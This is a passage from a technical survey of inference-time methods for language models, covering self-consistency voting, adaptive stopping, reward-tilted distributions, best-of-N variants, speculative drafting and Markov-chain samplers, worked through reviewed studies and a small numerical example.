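Many other methods have the model criticise its own work, and papers on them usually report gains over a single attempt. These methods also generate several times as much text, so a fairer baseline is a vote that uses the same number of tokens. In July 2026, Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* made that comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The study counted every generated token, including critiques and discarded drafts, and compared each method with self-consistency at the same average token count.

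Across 36 comparisons, no method was significantly better than voting, and in ten the method was significantly worse. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it over several rounds. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below a vote using the same amount of compute on GSM8K and 6.3 points below on MATH-500. A version of Reflexion, in which the model reflects on its errors and retries, trailed the vote by 5.5 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH-500 when Mirzaei forced it to run every round. Without that requirement, the smallest model never retried because it judged all its answers correct.

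In the cleanest test, Mirzaei compared voting with a form of best-of-N in which the model itself, rather than a reward model, picks the best of its eight samples. Both methods used the same samples. Voting did better by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, and by 5.3 and 17.3 points at 3 billion. At 7 billion, its advantage was 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The model's own picks did worse partly because the smallest model chose whichever candidate came first about three-quarters of the time.

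These results come from small models judging their own work without being trained to, so they aren't evidence against trained verifiers such as the one Cobbe and colleagues built. The models also do fairly well on the benchmarks used. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 90% of the GSM8K questions with a single sample, well above PaLM-540B's score with 40 votes in 2022.

### Why most hard problems can get worse while the average rises

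GPQA Diamond is a much harder benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options, and the wrong options are meant to look plausible. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, first published in August 2026, Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them before analysing the other 151, where the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

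Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The two results are compatible because voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. In an invented set of ten questions, suppose the correct answer has probability 0.25 on six, where a wrong answer is most likely, and probability 0.50 on the other four, where the correct answer is most likely. A single sample averages 35%. A vote over many samples gets only those four right, so average accuracy rises to 40% even though accuracy on the other six falls from 25% to 0%.

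Voting can also raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. When a wrong answer is the most likely, the correct one has a probability below one half, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. When the correct answer is the most likely of four options, it has a probability of at least one quarter, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

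The backfire rate therefore makes the loss sound worse than it was. It counts even a drop from 2% to zero, and a single sample usually failed on the questions where the most common answer was wrong. Llama was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But the average alone does not show that voting turned many occasional successes into near-certain failures.

Average accuracy can also rise with $N$ and later fall. Niu and colleagues cite work by Lingjiao Chen and others that found this pattern in 2024. Chen and colleagues traced it to a mixture of easy and hard questions, since more votes raise accuracy on the easy ones and lower it on the hard ones.

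### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Agreement among samples did not reliably identify the questions on which the leading answer was right. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least 75% of them agree on it, and otherwise uses the full 64. The rule used about a third fewer samples and kept accuracy within 0.2 points of always using 64 votes, but it did not avoid the backfires. Among questions where at least three-quarters of all samples agreed, Qwen's leading answer was correct 52.5% of the time. Llama's was correct 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least.

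Agreement measures how concentrated the answer distribution is, and a distribution can concentrate on a wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers can be explained by a stable preference on each question alone. They measured which wrong answers a model favoured in some batches of samples, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in other batches. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, and essentially all of it for five open-weight models. Independent samples can share an error because they all come from the same skewed distribution.

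That explains how wrong answers come to agree, but not why the model prefers them. Bahuguna calls the failure of agreement an open problem. A possible cause appeared in September 2026 in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). The study used Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long reasoning trace, so the weights were the same in both conditions, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

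Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little. Concentration through reasoning cannot fully explain Bahuguna's result, because those two models were not reasoning models. But even with reasoning off, Althoubi's models repeated the same wrong option on GPQA Diamond with a probability of 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.33 for an even spread over the three wrong options.

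Agreement carries some information about whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues report AUROC values from 0.61 to 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They describe agreement as graded evidence rather than certification, which seems right, since it can roughly rank questions but is much too weak to guarantee any single answer.

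The model's token probabilities don't improve the vote either. Bahuguna looked at the token that gives the chosen option and found that even in samples that disagreed with the leading answer, the model chose its option at median odds of at least 780 million to one. By that point, the reasoning trace has apparently already determined the answer. Several published methods weight votes by such confidence signals. Althoubi tried seven of them on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat the plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

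### Five votes from very small models

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (November 2026) compared a majority vote over five sampled answers with a single greedy answer on GSM8K and MATH-500. They used two models small enough to run on a laptop, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits. Voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of the questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. It improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and benchmark. For the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, it lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%.

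The failures here look different from those on GPQA Diamond. Qwen's five samples contained 3.8 different answers on average, and in 80% to 90% of the harmful cases the winning answer had at most two votes. In roughly half of these cases, the correct answer was among the five samples but was not selected. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples are the obvious remedy. With only five votes, however, the experiment cannot show whether the model is most likely to produce a wrong answer or whether the sample was too small to identify its most likely answer.

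One proposal is to use signals from the greedy pass, such as the gap between the two most probable tokens, to decide whether to vote at all. The proposed rules removed 36% to 79% of the computation and kept about 98% of the vote's accuracy. The 98% figure has a large uncertainty because the vote's accuracy was only 15% to 36%.

### Stopping when the leader is clear

A fixed number of votes wastes samples on easy questions. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples one completion at a time and checks after each whether the leader is already secure. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out the rule. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the two leading answers, and let $\theta$ be the first answer's true share of the votes that go to either of them. Starting from the assumption that every value of $\theta$ is equally likely, the votes lead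 to the distribution

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(v_1+1,\ v_2+1)$$

Sampling stops once the probability that $\theta$ exceeds one half passes a threshold, commonly 0.95. Three identical answers give a probability of 0.938, so a fourth is needed, which raises it to 0.969. If one answer disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes. A simpler method, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree.

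In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the savings against a fixed 40 votes on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, Adaptive-Consistency used an average of 11 to 15 samples, with practically the same accuracy. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, it used 27 to 35, because the samples disagreed for longer. Their own method estimates a question's difficulty from the model's internal activity before any sampling, and it cut the MATH-500 average to between 5 and 10. Using fewer samples may not save time, since a program can draw 40 independent samples in parallel but has to wait for each one under a sequential rule.

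Checking after every sample also raises the risk of stopping too soon by chance. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer rules whose guarantees hold however often the program checks. All of these rules certify that the leading answer is the model's most probable one, which can still be wrong. If the model almost always repeats the same mistake on a question, Adaptive-Consistency stops after four samples and returns the wrong answer.

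### Outputs with no short answer

An essay or a summary has no final answer to count. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) proposed showing all the samples to the model and asking it to pick the one most consistent with the others. This extends voting to free-form text and code, but it relies on the model to judge its own outputs, which small models did badly in Mirzaei's tests. Another approach converts each output into a vector that represents its meaning, then selects an output whose vector is close to many others. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) found that this consistently beat random selection on mathematics, code and summaries.

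For advice and explanations, the gains are small. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, drew up to 64 samples per prompt from three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They grouped the samples by meaning, or by final answer in mathematics, and returned the most central member of the largest group. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 10 to 29 points, but on open-ended prompts the average rating from a language-model judge rose by at most 0.30 on a ten-point scale. Universal self-consistency did about as well on the open-ended prompts, but its gains were uneven, and with one of the models the gain had disappeared by 64 samples.

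The samples were too similar for selection to matter. For the prompt "Should I buy a horse?", one model began all 64 answers the same way and varied only the factors it listed. On a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of that model's samples fell into a single group, compared with 38% before instruction tuning. Raising the temperature to 1.5 restored some variety but lowered quality by more than voting could recover.

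When samples do differ, the most common one may not be the best choice. Ahmed and Elafifi point out that on questions where reasonable people disagree, this kind of selection systematically discards the minority view, and the user gets no sign that there was one.

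## The reward-tilted distribution as a shared target, 2022 to 2025

Best-of-N and majority voting began as procedures, and researchers worked out their output distributions afterwards. The reverse approach is to specify the distribution that outputs should follow and then look for a way to sample from it. The most widely used target distribution comes from maximizing reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

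### Maximising reward with a charge for divergence

Fix a prompt and let $q$ be any distribution over its completions. The objective is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. When $\beta$ is zero, the best $q$ puts all its probability on the highest-scoring completion. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because expected reward does not measure variety.

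With a positive price the solution takes a few lines of algebra. Writing both terms as one sum gives

$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is not yet a distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum over all completions, and define

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

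Replacing the denominator with $Z q^*(y)$ and taking $\log Z$ out of the sum leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $q = q^*$. The tilted distribution $q^*$ is therefore the unique best choice, where the objective equals $\beta \log Z$.

The last formula also shows that a method's score on the objective falls below the maximum by $\beta$ times its divergence from $q^*$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) both use this quantity to measure a method's loss. In the six-completion example with $\beta = 1$, the base model scores 0.70, best-of-3 scores 0.90 and the tilted distribution scores 0.94. Always returning V2 scores −0.08, because its divergence of 2.08 from the base model exceeds its reward of 2.

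Some papers limit the divergence instead of penalizing it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the solution has the same form, with $\beta$ chosen so that the divergence equals the limit. Many papers write $\beta$ for the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, or the beliefs held before seeing evidence, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, or how well each completion fits the evidence. Multiplying the two and renormalising gives the posterior.

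In their example, $r(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that text $y$ is inoffensive. If $\beta = 1$, then $p(y)\,e^{r(y)}$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ and that $y$ is inoffensive. Dividing by its sum over all texts gives the model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Treating $e^{r(y)}$ as a probability requires rewards of zero or less, but subtracting a constant from every reward to meet this requirement leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

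The coefficient $\beta$ determines how strong the evidence is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a weak penalty as treating the observation as nearly certain, and a strong one as producing only a modest update. For an ordinary reward model, though, the score is fitted to people's comparisons and a developer picks $\beta$; nobody has measured a likelihood. Any error in the score carries over to the posterior, so with $\beta = 1$ the "evidence" favours V2 over each correct completion by a factor of 2.7.

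The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, so training and inference-time sampling can share a target. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train against a reward model, uses the objective above. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model as close as possible to $q^*$, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is the same one that justifies variational inference in general. An inference-time method can instead leave the weights unchanged and sample from $q^*$ or a distribution near it.

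Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without the divergence term makes the model degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence term accounts for the success. The formula for $q^*$ holds whether or not the training is described as reinforcement learning.

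They also acknowledged that the Bayesian view did not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues. This relationship follows if the base model's scores are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, tilting raises their mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that no method can exceed this gain when the scores' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

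### Why nobody samples from it directly

For a handful of completions, rejection sampling draws from $q^*$ exactly. A program draws $y$ from $p$ and accepts it with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. If it rejects $y$, it draws again. In the six-completion example with $\beta = 1$, it always accepts V2, accepts a correct completion 37% of the time and accepts W1 or V1 14% of the time. It needs about three draws per accepted completion.

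In practice, a reward model may have no known maximum score, and the maximum may be far above typical scores. If typical completions score 10 points below the maximum, rejection sampling at $\beta = 1$ accepts about one in 22,000.

Sampling token by token is also hard, because the tilted probability of the next token depends on the rewards of every completion that could follow it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. Practical methods therefore approximate the target. Some use Markov chains or particles, while the simplest start from a pool of complete samples, as best-of-N does.

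### Tilting the six completions

The example is small enough to compute $q^*$ exactly. The three correct completions have total weight $0.45\,e^{1/\beta}$, V2 has $0.125\,e^{2/\beta}$, and W1 and V1 together stay at 0.425. At $\beta = 1$ these weights are 1.223, 0.924 and 0.425, so $Z = 2.572$ and the chance of a correct answer is 1.223/2.572 = 0.476.

| $1/\beta$ | Chance of the correct answer | Chance of V2 | Average score | KL divergence from $p$ |
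|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.450 | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.494 | 0.253 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.359 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.314 | 0.645 | 1.61 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.937 | 1.94 | 1.76 |

Accuracy under the tilted distribution, which is an optimal solution to the objective, peaks at 0.494, when $1/\beta$ is about 0.61. With stronger tilting, accuracy falls towards zero while the score keeps rising. Best-of-N is a cruder method and shows the same pattern, but its accuracy peaks higher, at 0.593 with three samples.

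The tilted distribution is optimal only for the reward model's score. Best-of-3 has an average score of 1.25 and a divergence of 0.35. Tilting reaches the same average score with a lower divergence, 0.31, as the derivation guarantees, but only 46% of its answers are correct.

The spacing of the scores explains the difference. A correct completion scores one point more than W1 or V1, and V2 scores one point more than a correct completion. Tilting multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ for each point, so it favours V2 over correct completions as strongly as it favours correct completions over W1 and V1. Best-of-3 multiplies the odds of a correct completion against W1 or V1 by 7.3, but the odds of V2 against a correct completion by only 2.0, because it depends on rank and V2 outranks the correct completions by a small share of the probability.

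If V2 scored 1.1 instead of 2, tilting could reach an accuracy of 0.704 and beat best-of-N, whose results would stay the same because the ranking would not change. Best-of-N is therefore not better in general. It wins in the original example because tilting depends on the sizes of score differences, which a reward model may get wrong even where its ranking is right.

### When best-of-N matches the tilted distribution

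Yang and colleagues gave the first proof that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution. They made two strong assumptions. The model is memoryless, which means that it draws every token independently from the same probabilities, and the reward of a text is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens. For texts of $m$ tokens they allowed a divergence of $\delta$ per token, and set

$$N = e^{m\delta}$$

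As $m$ grows, the divergence of best-of-N from the tilted distribution, divided by $m$, goes to zero.

This follows from how often each token appears. In a long text of $m$ tokens drawn independently from the model's distribution $p$, the chance that the token frequencies match some other distribution $v$ is roughly $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(v \| p)}$. A set of $e^{m\delta}$ samples will therefore probably include every set of frequencies whose divergence from $p$ is below $\delta$, and almost none beyond it. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of these texts, so its token frequencies maximise reward within a divergence limit, which is the problem that tilting solves. Yang and colleagues completed the proof by showing that any method within the limit whose expected reward is nearly optimal must also be close to the tilted distribution.

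The theorem covers only the divergence per token, so the total over a long text can still grow. The required number of samples also grows exponentially with length. Even at $\delta = 0.01$, a 1,000-token text needs about 22,000 samples, and a 2,000-token text needs 485 million.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, removed the memoryless assumption. In their model, the next token can depend on a fixed window of earlier tokens, and the reward is a sum of local terms. The same limit holds, with the same exponential number of samples. The assumption about rewards still excludes many scores of interest, such as the correctness of a proof, which is not a sum of local terms.

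Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks outside the theorem's setting. They generated random base distributions and rewards over $K$ possible outputs and compared the two methods at equal divergence limits. With more than 1,000 outputs, the divergence between the methods stayed below 0.01 for every $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, they reported only that it stayed below 0.5. That is a loose match, since best-of-3 in the six-completion example is only 0.35 away from the base model.

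For finite $N$, Mroueh bounded the divergence between the best-of-N and tilted distributions when rewards are bounded. The bound has one factor that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ and another that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. For the six completions with $N = 3$ and a divergence limit of $\log 3$, the bound is over 400, while the actual divergence is 0.37. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) warns that best-of-N need not approximate the tilted distribution at finite sample sizes.

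Balasundaram and Rameshwar found the exact condition for a perfect match when scores are continuous. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a completion at quantile $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$, and tilting multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The two agree everywhere only if

$$r = b + \beta (N-1) \log u$$

for some constant $b$. Scores must then have a maximum $b$, and their distances below it must follow an exponential distribution. Under that condition each $N$ above 1 corresponds to one value of $\beta$. Under any other distribution of scores, the methods differ.

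### Tilting by rank

The two methods come much closer if the tilt uses each completion's quantile instead of its score. Gui and colleagues arrived at this version by replacing average reward with win rate in the objective. They argue that comparisons show only which of two completions people prefer, so any rescaling of the reward that keeps the order should be equally acceptable. Such a rescaling changes the average reward but not the win rate.

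Since the win rate is the average of $u$, maximising it under a divergence limit is the same problem as before with $u$ in place of $r$, and the solution is

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{c\,u(y)}$$

where a larger $c$ allows more divergence. Best-of-N nearly matches the win rate of this distribution, with the largest gap at $N = 2$, but that near-optimality carries over neither to average reward nor to true quality.

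In the six-completion example, the quantiles are 0.425 for W1 and V1, 0.875 for the correct completions and 1 for V2. Tilting by these values gives an accuracy of 0.620, slightly above best-of-N's 0.593. Counting ties as half when computing the quantiles lowers the accuracy to 0.531, still above the 0.494 from tilting by score. Most of best-of-N's advantage in the example therefore comes from using ranks.

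Khalaf and colleagues found a small change to best-of-N that brings it even closer to the quantile tilt. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, and uses the result as the number of samples. For a fixed number, the reweighting factor is a power of $u$. Averaging over Poisson-distributed numbers turns the powers into an exponential, and the factor becomes

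$$(1 + \mu u)\, e^{\mu (u-1)}$$

When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the method's divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average score. Khalaf and colleagues treat uniform scores as a mild assumption, because a program can convert any scores to quantiles. But after this conversion, the method approximates a tilt by rank, which in the example gives quite different answers from a tilt by score.

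### Soft best-of-N

Another modification keeps the original scores and makes the final choice random. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, analysed this procedure, with $\lambda$ as their name for $\beta$:

1. Draw $N$ completions from the base model.
2. Compute the score $r_i$ of each one.
3. Return completion $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\lambda}$.

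*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) shows how this method connects the others. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the random choice always picks the highest-scoring sample, which is best-of-N. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, every sample becomes equally likely to be chosen, and the output is an ordinary draw from $p$. If $\lambda$ stays fixed and $N$ grows, the output distribution approaches $q^*$, because the pool increasingly resembles $p$ and the third step applies the tilt to the pool.

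Verdun and colleagues proved how fast this happens. If $q_N$ is the distribution of soft best-of-N's outputs, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q_N) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r/\lambda})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\lambda}]^2}\right)$$

with the variance and average taken over the base model. The right-hand side shrinks like $1/N$, and they proved that no faster rate is possible in general. The bound is large when a few rare completions carry most of the weight $e^{r/\lambda}$, since a small pool will often miss them.

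For the six completions with $\lambda = 1$ and $N = 3$, the bound is 0.18 and the actual divergence is 0.05. The chance of a correct answer is 0.520, higher than the target's 0.476, because a pool of three often contains no copy of V2. Larger pools are more likely to contain one, so approximating a flawed target more closely can make the answers worse.

The number of samples needed grows quickly as the tilt gets stronger. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\lambda)/N$, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. By this bound, three samples are enough to get within 0.1 of the target at $\lambda = 1$, but about 55,000 are needed at $\lambda = 0.1$. The bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0, so it isn't useful for best-of-N itself, which is that limiting case. In one of the paper's examples, with three outputs of probability 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, best-of-N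 stayed visibly short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence until $N$ was about 50. Soft best-of-N could get close to it with a suitable $\lambda$.

Longer texts also require more samples. Verdun and colleagues considered texts of $m$ independent tokens, where the reward is the average of the tokens' rewards. Nearly all long texts then score close to the mean, so the number of whole texts that must be sampled to raise the average reward by $\epsilon$ grows exponentially with $m\epsilon^2$. Selecting at each token avoids this growth but requires a call to the reward model for every token. They acknowledge that real text does not fit these assumptions, but the result gives a reason to select after each reasoning step, as a compromise between selecting whole texts and selecting single tokens.

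The choice between hard selection and tilting may matter less on real prompts than the theory suggests. When Aouad and colleagues weighted each response in their pools by its exponentiated score instead of taking the best one, peak true reward still grew in the same way with more preference data, though the two methods may return different responses.

### Drafts from a smaller model

All these methods need many samples from the base model, which is costly when that model is large. A smaller draft model can supply them if the weights correct for the difference. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, start from an identity. If $s$ is the draft model's distribution, then

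$$p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} = s(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) + \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{s(y)}}{\beta}\right)$$

Tilting the large model by $r$ is the same as tilting the draft model by an adjusted reward, $r + \beta \log(p/s)$. If the draft model writes a text twice as often as the large model would, the correction halves that text's weight. The large model still has to compute $p(y)$, but it can score a finished draft in one parallel pass, which is much faster than generating the text token by token.

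Their algorithm applies soft best-of-N one reasoning step at a time:

1. The draft model writes $n$ candidates for the next step.
2. A process reward model, which scores partial solutions, rates each candidate, and the large model supplies its probability.
3. The program picks a candidate at random with weights based on the adjusted rewards.
4. If the chosen candidate's adjusted reward is at least a threshold, the program keeps it. Otherwise the large model writes $n$ new candidates, and the program picks one by ordinary soft best-of-N.

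The correction fails if the draft model can never write something that the large model would. Geuter and colleagues therefore assume that $p(y)/s(y)$ is bounded, and prove that steps 1 to 3 then approach the tilted distribution for a single reasoning step as $n$ grows. The theorem does not cover the threshold in step 4, which they added because it improved accuracy.

The theorem also does not explain the experiments. The required $n$ grows at least as fast as $e^{2R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest reward. With rewards up to 1 and the experimental setting of $\beta = 0.05$, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the target would take more than $10^{18}$ candidates per step, but the experiments used at most 256.

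Geuter and colleagues tested Qwen models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, pairing draft models of 1.5 billion and 1.7 billion parameters with large models of 7 billion and 14 billion, respectively. The method was more accurate than soft best-of-N with the draft model alone. It approached the accuracy of soft best-of-N with the large model and in some settings exceeded it. With the larger pair and 16 candidates, it completed 51% more reasoning steps per second than the large model, with a relative loss in accuracy of about 3%. Its solutions had slightly more steps, so the saving in total time was smaller, at most 28%.

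The program kept between 77% and 92% of the drafted steps. Some of the rejected steps were correct but used wording the large model would rarely produce. Without the threshold, accuracy was clearly lower for small $n$ but caught up as $n$ increased, which fits the idea that a larger pool of drafts covers more of what the large model would produce.

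## Markov chains and particle methods for the tilted distribution, 2024 to 2025

Soft best-of-N can only return a completion from its pool. Markov chains and particle methods, which are older statistical techniques, instead guide the sampling towards the tilted distribution $q^*$.

### Metropolis–Hastings

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the previous one. Here each state is a complete text. Metropolis–Hastings builds a chain whose states, in the long run, follow a chosen target distribution. It needs only the unnormalised target $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which a program can compute for any single completion. It does not need $Z$, the sum over all completions. Each step goes as follows:

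1. From the current completion $y$, draw a candidate $y'$ from a proposal distribution $g(y' \mid y)$.
2. Compute the acceptance probability

$$A = \min\left(1,\ \frac{q^*(y')\,g(y \mid y')}{q^*(y)\,g(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

3. Move to $y'$ with probability $A$. Otherwise stay at $y$ and record it again.

The constant $Z$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The two $g$ terms correct for a proposal distribution that is more likely to generate some completions than others.

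To see why the chain settles on the target, suppose that its current state already follows $q^*$. The probability of being at $y$ and then moving to $y'$ is

$$q^*(y)\,g(y' \mid y)\,A = \min\big(q^*(y)\,g(y' \mid y),\ q^*(y')\,g(y \mid y')\big)$$

Swapping $y$ and $y'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so equal amounts of probability move in each direction. This property, called detailed balance, means that once the chain's distribution matches the target, it stays there. The distribution also converges to the target from any starting point if the chain can get from any completion to any other and doesn't cycle through them in a fixed pattern.

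The simplest proposal draws a new completion from the base model, regardless of the current one. Then $g(y' \mid y) = p(y')$, the base probabilities cancel, and the acceptance probability is $\min(1, e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta})$. In the six-completion example with $\beta = 1$, the program accepts a move from V2 to C1 with probability $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and always accepts the reverse move. The target probabilities of V2 and C1 are 0.359 and 0.159. The flow from V2 to C1 is therefore 0.359 × 0.15 × 0.37 ≈ 0.020, which equals the flow back, 0.159 × 0.125 × 1 ≈ 0.020.

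| Steps after one base sample | Chance of the correct answer | Chance of V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.260 |
| 5 | 0.496 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.356 |
| Limit | 0.476 | 0.359 |

The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs to come within a set distance of its target. Here eight steps bring every probability within 0.01 of its target value. The speed depends on the largest factor by which the target raises any completion's probability. For V2 that factor is 2.87, and each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 1/2.87 \approx 0.65$. If a tilt made some completion a million times more likely, the chain would need on the order of a million steps.

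A Markov chain that proposes a fresh completion at each step needs about as many draws as rejection sampling, so it offers little advantage. Karan and Du call mixing times that may grow exponentially the main practical drawback of MCMC, and the problem is worse for long texts because there are so many possible ones. A useful chain therefore needs proposals that build on the current completion.

### Cutting a completion and regenerating the rest

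Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced *QUEST*, a sampler for machine translation. It proposes a new translation by picking a position uniformly at random in the current text, keeping everything before it, and having the language model write a new ending. Earlier samplers changed one word at a time. On one test sentence, single-word changes almost always lowered the quality score, while about half of the regenerated endings raised it.

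The acceptance probability becomes very simple when the target is the tilted distribution and the base model writes the endings. The two texts share everything before the cut, so the ratio of their base probabilities is the ratio for the endings alone:

$$\frac{q^*(y')}{q^*(y)} = e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta}\ \frac{p(y'_{\ge i} \mid x, y_{<i})}{p(y_{\ge i} \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The proposal ratio contains the same two endings the other way up, since the return move has to regenerate the old ending. It also contains the chance of choosing the same cut, which is $1/|y|$ on the way out and $1/|y'|$ on the way back, where $|y|$ is the length in tokens. What remains is

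$$A = \min\left(1,\ e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta}\, \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

If two texts have equal scores, the program accepts a move from 200 tokens to 250 with probability 0.8. It needs only a model that can continue a given prefix and a reward model to score the result, without access to token probabilities. These probabilities cancel only if the model writes endings from the same distribution $p$ that defines the target. If a different model or a lower temperature is used for the endings, the program must compute their probabilities under both distributions.

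Keeping a prefix makes drastic changes less common, but it also preserves early mistakes. If a solution's error lies in the first 5% of its tokens, only about one proposal in 20 can remove it.

### QUEST and machine translation

Faria and colleagues wanted a varied set of good translations, so QUEST returns many states of the chain instead of one. Its main experiments used a target proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, without the base model's probabilities. In a preliminary comparison, the tilted distribution gave similar quality and slightly less variety.

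The tests used two translation models with 7 billion parameters, Tower and ALMA, on recent test sets for English paired with German and Russian, in both directions. The reward came from a learned metric that needs no reference translation, and the results were scored with a second metric, which reduced the risk of rewarding texts that merely exploited the first. QUEST, run for 128 steps, gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than 128 ordinary samples at a range of temperatures in six of eight combinations of model and direction. From German to English, QUEST scored higher on the metric used as its reward but worse on the second. Quality lagged most on longer passages, where Faria and colleagues suspect that the metric is less reliable.

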